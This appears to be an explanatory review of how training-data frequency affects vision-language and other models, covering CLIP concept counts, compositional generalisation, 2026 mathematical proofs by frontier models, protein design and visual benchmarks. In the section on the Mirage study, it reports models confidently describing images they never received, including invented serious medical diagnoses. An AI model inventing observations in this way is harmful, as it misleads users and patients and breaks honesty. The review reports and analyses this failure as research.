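| Training set | Count of 0 | 1–10 | 10–100 | 100–1,000 | 1,000–10,000 |
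|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CC-3M (3 million examples) | 4.3% | 12.0% | 17.2% | 27.5% | 39.2% |
| CC-12M (12 million) | 16.5% | 25.6% | 32.1% | 45.7% | 57.1% |
| YFCC-15M (15 million) | 20.8% | 25.1% | 29.7% | 38.7% | 46.0% |
| LAION-400M (400 million) | 51.8% | 52.1% | 57.1% | 61.3% | 70.7% |

In the bottom row, three tenfold steps from the 1–10 group add 18.6 points, or about 6 per step. If a concept gains 6 points when its count rises from 1,000 to 10,000, then by the formula it would gain another 6 at 100,000 and 6 more at a million. These three gains would require 9,000, 90,000 and 900,000 extra examples, respectively. This growth is the "exponential data" of the paper's title. The straight line is only an approximation, since the actual steps in that row are 5.0, 4.2 and 9.4 points.

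The table also shows that a model's score on a concept depends on much more than how many examples of it were in the training data. The LAION-400M model scored 52.1% on concepts with 1 to 10 examples, while the CC-3M model scored 39.2% on concepts with more than 1,000. Each column contains different concepts for each dataset, so the comparison is rough. Even so, a model trained on a large dataset evidently learns a lot that carries over to concepts it has rarely trained on.

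Collecting more web data does not make rare concepts less rare relative to others. More than two-thirds of concepts appeared a negligible number of times relative to the size of the dataset. Concept counts in different datasets had correlations of 0.63 to 0.97, even though the datasets' creators collected and filtered them differently.

To test rare concepts, Udandarao and colleagues built "Let It Wag!", a test set of 130,000 photographs of 290 rare concepts. All 40 CLIP models they tried did worse on it than on ImageNet. The paper's main text gives the drop as up to 20 points, but its full results show drops of 11.5 to 36.8. A small model trained on LAION-400M scored 60.2% on ImageNet and 32.9% on the new test set, while one of the best models scored 83.4% and 71.9%, so rarity seems to hurt stronger models less. Some of the drop may be because the concepts are hard to tell apart, not because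 they are rare. Many are bird species or aircraft models, and most people would also find it harder to tell an Airbus A310 from similar jets than a dog from a bus.

### Counts of zero

Models trained on the three smaller datasets did clearly better on concepts with a few counted examples than on concepts with none. The LAION-400M model in the table did about equally well on both groups, and two other models trained on the same data did slightly better on the zero-count concepts. A count of zero in LAION-400M may therefore not mean that a concept was absent from training.

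Many of the concepts with a count of zero probably do appear in the training data. Udandarao and colleagues counted an image only if the image tagger detected the concept and the caption contained the concept's own words. A photograph of a Japanese chin captioned "our new puppy" would not count. The GPT-4 descriptions helped the tagger with synonyms but did not help the caption search, and the tagger's strict threshold meant that it would also miss some images, which the researchers accepted. For a model trained on LAION-400M, a zero-count concept may therefore often be a density shift (rare in the training data) rather than a support shift (absent from it).

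The counts can also be too high, because words such as "watch", "bear" and "bar" have several meanings. This may explain why accuracy dips for the most frequent concepts in some of the plots.

The model may also recognise some absent concepts from familiar parts. The red-necked grebe had a count of zero, but a model that has learned what grebes and red necks look like could still identify it.

### Whether frequency is the cause

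Models may do better on common concepts because those concepts are easier to recognise, or because the training data contains more pictures that closely resemble the test pictures. Udandarao and colleagues tested the second explanation by removing the 50 million most similar images from a training set of 200 million. Accuracy fell substantially but was still higher for more common concepts. However, they chose the images by their similarity to ImageNet's photographs, so the control is weaker for the other tests. The relationship between frequency and accuracy also held for a model trained on 30 million artificial images and captions with a different mix of concepts.

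Neither control changes only how often a concept occurs. *Dynamic Cluster Data Sampling for Efficient and Long-Tail-Aware Vision-Language Pre-training* (2026) comes closer, because it describes a way of training CLIP that samples rare concepts more often. The resulting model beat a standard one on rare concepts after training on half as many samples, and did almost as well on common ones. Frequency therefore seems to be part of the cause, but it may not be the whole explanation, because the method also beat training on a random selection of the same size on common concepts.

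Newer correlational studies still don't separate a concept's rarity from its difficulty. *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?* (2026) reports that vision-language models do worse on emotions whose names are rarer in books, such as contempt and helplessness. But contempt may also be harder to read from a face than joy is.

Text-only models also have trouble with rare material. In *LongTail-Swap* (2025), language models did much worse on rare words than on frequent words in their own training data. Increasing the training text from 10 million to 100 million words, without enlarging the model, improved performance on the rare words. Adding pictures helps with a rare word only if they show what the word refers to.

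### Training without drawings

A style of picture can be rare too. CLIP's high accuracy on sketches is weaker evidence that it generalises far beyond photographs than it once seemed, because web data contain many sketches. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, removed every training image that resembled a test sketch more closely than ImageNet's training photographs did. Removing these 8.3 million images, out of about 200 million, lowered accuracy on the sketches only from 50.2% to 44.8%. A network trained on ImageNet alone, with equal accuracy on photographs, would be expected to score about 14%. The researchers concluded that close matches in the training data were not the main reason for CLIP's success.

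The earlier study's method removed a sketch of a dog if the test contained a similar one, but left many other sketches in place. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, corrected for this. They trained a classifier to separate photographs from drawings, paintings and other renditions, and found that renditions still made up at least 6.4% of a training set from that study. They then trained CLIP on three sets of 57 million images and tested it on cleaned collections of photographs and renditions.

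| Training images | Accuracy on photographs | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random selection from the web data | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Photographs, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP's accuracy on renditions was less than half as high when they were filtered out of its training data. On most of the rendition tests, the ratio between the two accuracies stayed near 0.4 as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, so adding photographs alone did not close the gap. The earlier experiment had mostly created a density shift, whereas this one came close to a support shift. It fell short because the researchers set the classifier to be correct for 98% of the images it labelled as photographs. If that rate held for the full set of 57 million, about a million images that were not photographs would have remained.

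Still, 17.8% is far above chance, so some of what the model learned from photographs carried over to drawings. Models trained on more photographs also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on renditions.

*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2025) examines what a model needs to recognise, for example, a sketched dog when it has trained on photographs of dogs but not on sketches of them. With photographs alone, accuracy on sketches was 19.5%. Adding other styles, such as paintings and clip art, raised it to 30.1%. Adding sketches of other categories as well unexpectedly lowered it to 28.1%.

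The researchers suspected that a model trained on sketches of cats but not dogs might learn the shortcut that a sketch always shows one of the sketched categories, and then call a sketched dog a cat. When they instead used sketches of categories that were not among the possible answers, accuracy rose to 36.9%, compared with 44.3% when they trained on sketches of the tested categories. Variety in the training data recovered much of the lost accuracy but not all, and it did not help with very rough doodles, which share few visual features with other styles.

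### New combinations of familiar things

No dataset can contain every combination of concepts. A thousand adjectives and ten thousand nouns make ten million pairs, and even LAION-400M lacks many ordinary ones, such as "melted apple". Udandarao and colleagues analysed concepts only one at a time, so their results don't show whether a model can recognise a new combination from its parts.

Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, found that it often can. They tested CLIP models on matching pictures with captions and picked out the items whose objects had all occurred in training, but never all together. When the models had to find the right picture for a caption, they did about as well on these as on familiar combinations. They did slightly worse when choosing a caption for a picture. The frequencies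 of the separate objects predicted success, combined as a geometric mean:

average frequency = (f₁ × f₂ × … × fₙ)^(1/n).

Suppose horses occur 10,000 times in the training data and accordions 100 times. The geometric mean for a picture of both is 1,000. Increasing either count tenfold would raise the mean to about 3,160, but this would take 900 new examples of accordions or 90,000 of horses. This is why Wiedemer and colleagues advise developers to balance how often objects occur.

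The test is fairly lenient. A combination of four objects counted as new even if every pair of them had occurred together, and the right picture only had to be among the model's top ten results. If a query includes an accordion and a horse, and only one picture in the collection has an accordion, a model can find that picture while ignoring the horse.

Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, found a clearer drop in accuracy for unusual combinations of concepts. They measured how strongly two words are associated in LAION-400M's captions using pointwise mutual information, which adjusts for how common each word is. They then generated 200,000 images, each pairing an ImageNet category with something else, and asked CLIP to identify the category. Accuracy was 14 percentage points lower for the least associated 5%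 of pairs than for the most associated 5%, a relative drop of about 30%. The gap was only slightly smaller for the largest of four models (13.4 points) than for the smallest (14.8 points).

An image generator may draw unusual pairs badly, so the researchers also pasted small pictures of other objects into real photographs. Accuracy was again lower for unusual pairs, by up to 10 points. This shows that changing the pasted object changes CLIP's answer, but not that frequency in the training data is the reason. Fine-tuning CLIP on such edited photographs cut the gap to 1 point on new edited photographs but made little difference on the generated images.

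The two studies are compatible. A caption that mentions both a horse and an accordion gives CLIP two clues for finding the right picture, but having both objects in an image makes it harder for the model to name the one correct category.

Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained networks from scratch to name two properties of an object, such as its colour and shape, and controlled which pairings appeared in training. Even with four times as many training images, but no added pairings, accuracy was 60% to 80% lower on new pairings than on familiar ones. But each colour in that experiment appeared with only one shape. If every red object is a square and every blue one a circle, a label could refer to either the colour or the shape, and adding more images of the same pairings does not remove the ambiguity.

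Their more informative experiments varied the share of possible pairings that appeared in training. When training covered fewer than 10% of them, the networks did no better than chance on new pairings. They reached 60% to 80% accuracy at moderate coverage, and above 90% on most datasets only when training covered at least three-quarters of the pairings. Web data cover a far smaller share for most adjectives and nouns.

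A model can manage with much less if its representations are additive, meaning that the representation of a red square is the sum of one part for red and one for square. It can then work out a blue square from three familiar objects:

blue square = red square + blue circle − red circle.

Uselis and colleagues proved that if representations are perfectly additive and their parts are sufficiently independent, two pairings per colour and per shape are enough to classify all other colour-shape pairings. When they tested this on CLIP and DINOv2, accuracy was above 90% for some properties but much lower for others. CLIP did best on colour and DINOv2 on shape.

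In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (Uselis, Dittadi and Oh, 2026), the same researchers proved a partial converse. Under standard training, a model that handles every new combination correctly and consistently must have additive representations, with different properties in perpendicular directions. On a scale where 1 means perfectly additive, existing vision models scored 0.4 to 0.6, and those with higher scores did better on new combinations.

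Not every concept adds up in this way. *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* (2026) points out that black shoes and a black horse are roughly the same colour, whereas "before a game" looks nothing like "before an exam". Captions also seldom mention time. Only about 0.2% of LAION's captions are relevant to reasoning about it, while the word "black" alone occurs in 3.2%. People leave out of captions what they expect others to see or infer, so training on captioned pictures can leave some of the gaps that pictures were supposed to fill.

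## Frontier models across mathematics, proteins and vision

Captions leave out what anyone can see in the picture, while mathematicians write out their reasoning at length. If models are limited by their training data, the strongest ones should be better at proving theorems than at reading simple facts off a picture, though most people find the picture easier. Results from late 2026 partly fit this prediction.

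### Two open problems

New theorems are unusually clear evidence that a model can produce something its training text did not contain. The solution to an open problem can hardly have leaked into the training data, as a benchmark question may have, because nobody had written one.

In December 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, with a proof of the main result in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. Topologists treat two spaces as the same if they can stretch and bend one into the other without tearing or gluing. A stricter standard also requires the change to be smooth, with no corners or creases. According to the conjecture, any smooth four-dimensional space that is a sphere by the first standard is also one by the second. Mathematicians call a counterexample an exotic sphere. John Milnor found exotic spheres in seven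 dimensions in 1956, and in 1982 Michael Freedman showed that every candidate in four dimensions meets the first standard, but before the model's proof nobody could show that any of them failed the second (MeteoWeb, *OpenAI scuote la matematica*, 2026).

To show that two spaces differ, mathematicians look for an invariant, a quantity that the permitted changes cannot alter. For example, a mug cannot be stretched into a ball because stretching never removes the hole in its handle. OpenAI's model constructed infinitely many candidate spheres and distinguished them from the ordinary one using Khovanov homology, an invariant that Mikhail Khovanov devised in the 1990s. 72news.ru's *OpenAI заявила об опровержении гипотезы Пуанкаре* (2026) reports that the model constructed the spaces by established methods, and that the topologist Ciprian Manolescu thinks the proof contains new ideas and rests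 partly on his own work.

The model also found a second proof, which uses gauge theory, a branch of mathematics with roots in physics. The Lean proof follows a version of this second proof, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 声称攻克四维光滑庞加莱猜想，六篇论文 465 页数学证明仍待独立验证*. The Lean proof covers the claim that the conjecture is false, but not the papers' further results, such as the existence of infinitely many different exotic spheres.

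The other result concerns 3-SAT, a standard problem in computer science. A 3-SAT formula joins conditions such as "x or y or not z", and the task is to decide whether some choice of true or false for each variable satisfies all of them. Trying every choice for n variables takes about 2ⁿ steps. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis, that every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps for some fixed c above zero.

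OpenAI and Anthropic each refuted the hypothesis in October 2026. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow explains OpenAI's algorithm in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on a blog he shares with a colleague. Apart from smaller factors, its running time is

2^(O(n × log log n / √(log n))).

The factor multiplying n shrinks as n grows. Ignoring constants and using base-2 logarithms, it is about 0.66 when n is 2¹⁰⁰ and 0.02 when n is 2^1,000,000. It eventually falls below any fixed c, so the hypothesis is false. The algorithms have no practical use. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, estimates that Anthropic's original version would overtake the best existing methods only at around 2^(2.2 trillion) variables, and that his improvements lower this to 2^(8.6 billion).

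The training text probably favoured the exponential time hypothesis (ETH). *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) estimates that "hundreds if not thousands" of published lower bounds assumed it. A model that could only continue the usual line of argument would have assumed it too. But computer scientists always labelled it a hypothesis, so a model could refute it without rejecting anything its training text presented as proved.

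### New proofs from familiar steps

The data-processing inequality does not rule out such discoveries, because a theorem follows from axioms and definitions that are in the textbooks. A mathematician or a model lacks only the computation needed to reach it. In contrast, no amount of computation could reveal which pier has the lighthouse if the text does not include that fact. Text may leave out less in mathematics than in any other subject.

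Whether a new proof is out of distribution depends on whether one considers the whole proof or its parts. *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (Anthropic, 2026) cites 92 earlier works, including Stephen Cook's 1971 paper on the complexity of theorem proving and several works on the octonions, an eight-dimensional number system that seems to have little to do with logic puzzles.

The algorithm turns the formula into a network in which every node holds a table of numbers and every link has a string of bits. Multiplying the matching table entries and adding the products over all possible strings gives the number of solutions. Doing this directly would take too long, so the algorithm rewrites the sum as a combination of easier sums, some added and some subtracted. It then merges groups of nodes and repeats the procedure on the merged network. Majdoddin shows how one round works on four nodes,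 using fast matrix multiplication and the eight-square identity, a nineteenth-century formula closely related to the octonions. These methods already existed, but nobody had combined them in this way.

Liang and colleagues' bound on step-by-step composition assumes that the right combination has already been found. Anthropic's model found the core algorithm with no human input, writing 14 million tokens, perhaps 10 million words, in the process. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler proofs within days. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) describes another simplification, an 18-page, self-contained proof that Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass completed a month later with extensive help from ChatGPT. The speed of these simplifications suggests that the individual steps were within experts' reach and that the search was the hard part, although almost any proof is easier to simplify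 than to discover.

A search also needs a way to recognise success. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of proving a theorem on each independent attempt. Over 500 attempts, the chance of at least one correct proof is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or about 99.3%. A proof checker can then automatically find a correct proof among hundreds of wrong ones. A solved problem is therefore good evidence of what a model can do at its best, but not of how often it is right. Companies also announce the problems their models solve, but seldom the ones their models fail to solve.

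Fortnow doubts that new combinations will solve every problem. In *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026), he writes that P versus NP, the most famous open question in his field, needs new techniques that AI will not find on its own. In 2022 he did not imagine that models would be finding proofs within five years, and he says he has given up predicting what AI will prove next.

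His distinction may be hard to apply, since Manolescu already credits the exotic-sphere proof with new ideas. An Anthropic model has also proved Valiant's conjecture, which had been open since 1979, and the proof passed automated checks in Lean. The conjecture is the counterpart of P versus NP for calculations made of additions and multiplications. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* explains it through the determinant, a number that school pupils compute as ad − bc for a two-by-two table. Fast methods exist for the determinants of large tables, but the conjecture says that none exist for the permanent, which has the same terms with only plus signs. Resolving P versus NP is widely expected to require the same kind of result, a proof that no fast method exists, so the model's proof weakens Fortnow's doubt but doesn't remove it.

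### Designing proteins

A protein is a chain of smaller molecules called amino acids, and biologists write it as a string of letters. This format suits a language model, but whether a protein binds to its target is a physical fact that does not follow from axioms. A model can only estimate it from training data about other proteins, and a laboratory has to test the estimate.

OpenAI reports in *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* (2026) that its general-purpose models can design new proteins by reasoning and writing code, a task usually done by specialised biology models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on designs by GPT-6.2 showed evidence of binding to all five targets. About 11% of the designs bound, according to *OpenAI says 11% of protein designs bound to targets* (UA.News, 2026), a summary of a report in *Nature*.

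A success rate of one in nine can be valuable in a laboratory that tests many candidates. If each design had an independent 11% chance of binding, testing 20 would give a 90% chance of finding at least one that binds. As with the theorems, one success may be enough because a reliable test can identify it. Besides binding, a useful drug also has to be safe and have the right effect.

The result shows that the models' competence extends beyond mathematics, but not how much of the work they did. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose which candidates to test. A control experiment could run those specialised models without GPT-6.2's designs, on the same targets and with the same number of laboratory tests. If they also reached an 11% success rate, GPT-6.2 would have contributed little to that rate, though it might still have saved a biologist's time.

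### Questions that people find easy

*Humanity's First Exam*, by Kelly and colleagues (2026) at Google, tests models on 544 questions that people find easy. The researchers built them from questions that some model had already answered wrongly. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently, across repeated tries and close variants of each question.

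The drop shows that the errors are spread across many questions. If a model failed on the same few questions every time, its score would barely change when it had to repeat them. If it had an independent 97% chance on every try, it would get a question right five times in a row 86% of the time. The real test also varied the questions, so this calculation is only an illustration, but it does suggest that the models often make mistakes on questions they can answer. Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks measure a model's best performance but not its worst, and a mathematical discovery is an extreme case of best performance.

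Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers. This figure would mean less if most of the questions had pictures, because a model that read text and images equally well would then make mostly visual errors. Extra reasoning also helped far less with visual questions than with text, which is more informative. This is consistent with the geometry problems in which Qwen3-VL misread a diagram and kept reasoning from it without correcting the mistake.

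How bad the models' vision looks depends heavily on the test. *HumanSightBench* (2026) has 2,876 visual questions, all of which people have solved. The best of eight models answered only 65.6% correctly, even with three tries at each. *FlowBench* (2026) tests whether a viewer can work out how a scene changes after a movement. GPT-6 Astra did better than people in every category of questions about real scenes. It scored 94.2% on questions about relations, such as which object is closer, while people scored 87.2%. On questions that involve a distance threshold, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. These margins are approximate because people and models answered different subsets of the questions. On simulated scenes, people still did better than every model that had no special training.

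Models can judge distances in a photograph better than people and still miss something that a child would notice, so "bad at vision" is a poor summary of these results. *Humanity's First Exam* and *HumanSightBench* use questions chosen to be answerable by people, and the first also favoured questions that models had previously failed. Such tests are good at finding weaknesses but give little evidence of how common those weaknesses are in everyday use. Choosing questions that models find easy and people find hard would have made people look worse at vision.

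### Descriptions of pictures that do not exist

A model can also answer a visual question without an image. In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026) wrote 200 questions that refer to an image, such as one about the type of fracture visible in an X-ray, and sent them to models with no image attached. The right response is to say that the image is missing. All the leading models tested instead confidently described visual details, on average more than 60% of the time. With extra instructions of the kind benchmark testers often add, most models did so 90% to 100% of the time.

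The invented details included number plates and expiry dates. When Asadi and colleagues asked Gemini 3 Pro to diagnose medical images they had not supplied, it often reported serious conditions, including heart attacks and skin cancer. This bias towards disease is dangerous because a failed upload could produce a plausible report on a patient whose scan the model never received. Some bias is understandable, since a request for a diagnosis suggests that something is wrong.

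The researchers then ran ordinary picture benchmarks with the pictures removed. The table compares two models on three of them, which cover university subjects (MMMU-Pro), medicine (MedXpertQA-MM) and microscopy (MicroVQA). The scores without pictures come from the paper's counts of correct answers.

| Benchmark | Guessing | GPT-5.1 without pictures | GPT-5.1 with pictures | Gemini 3 Pro without pictures | Gemini 3 Pro with pictures |
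|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU-Pro | 25% | 47.9% | 76.0% | 44.6% | 81.0% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 20% | 43.9% | 65.5% | 37.9% | 77.8% |
| MicroVQA | 20% | 43.8% | 61.5% | 32.1% | 68.8% |

Asadi and colleagues report that models kept 70% to 80% of their accuracy, on average, without the images. This overstates how much the models can answer from the text alone, because it includes lucky guesses. On a yes-or-no test, a model that scores 70% with images and guesses at random without them would still keep 71% of its accuracy. With chance accuracy subtracted from both scores, GPT-5.1 kept 45% of its score on MMMU-Pro and 57% on MicroVQA, which are still large shares for tests meant to measure vision.

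The table also conflicts with the paper's claim that, for every model and benchmark, the score without pictures was larger than what the pictures added. For Gemini 3 Pro, the pictures added 36.7 points on MicroVQA, more than the 32.1% it scored without them. The same is true on MedXpertQA-MM. The counts may come from a different run than the main results, but they clearly show that Gemini 3 Pro used the pictures a good deal.

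Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only, 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on the questions and answers of a chest X-ray benchmark, without the X-rays. On new questions from the same benchmark, it beat all the leading models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It cannot have learned to read X-rays without seeing any, so it must have learned which answers tend to be correct on this benchmark, much as the text-only model did in Brown and colleagues' experiment. The radiologists had not trained on more than half a million similar questions, as the model had, so the comparison exposes a flaw in the benchmark and does not measure their skill.

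To repair the benchmarks, the researchers removed every question that any of three models had answered correctly without its picture, which left about a quarter of the questions. With pictures, GPT-5.1 scored 15.4% on the remaining MicroVQA questions, below the 20% expected from guessing. This suggests that the procedure removed too much. Besides questions with textual clues, it removed easy questions and those that a model happened to guess, leaving a set on which the models' default answer is usually wrong. Liu and colleagues' filter was gentler, because one lucky guess was not enough to remove a question.

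Asadi and colleagues suspect that training on images and text together causes the behaviour, since a model earns the same reward for a right answer whether or not it used the picture. Han and colleagues warned that blind tuning could have the same effect. Asadi and colleagues did not test the cause directly, and they do not claim that models never use images.

The newest models in the study were GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5. All three have since had successors, so the results do not show whether current models still describe missing pictures. Within the study, newer versions were not reliably better, and some invented pictures more often than the versions they replaced. However, a developer could probably train a model to check whether an image is attached, which is much easier than improving its perception. The errors in *Humanity's First Exam* differ because those models had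 the pictures and misread them.

### Undisclosed training data

None of these results can show what text alone contributes. The GPT-6, Gemini and Claude models accept images as well as text, and their developers do not disclose the full training data. The theorems came from internal models, about which outsiders know even less. Proofs consist almost entirely of words and symbols, so it is reasonable to suppose that the ability to produce them comes mostly from training on text, though reinforcement learning probably contributed too.

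The visual errors are equally hard to trace. A model may misread a picture because its vision encoder discards a detail, because its training images seldom showed that detail, or because the language model fails to use the encoder's output. These causes are easier to separate in GLM-5.2, the frozen text-only model in Lee and colleagues' experiment. Developers could separate them in their strongest systems by training one copy with images and another without, then giving both the same theorems, protein targets and written descriptions of scenes.
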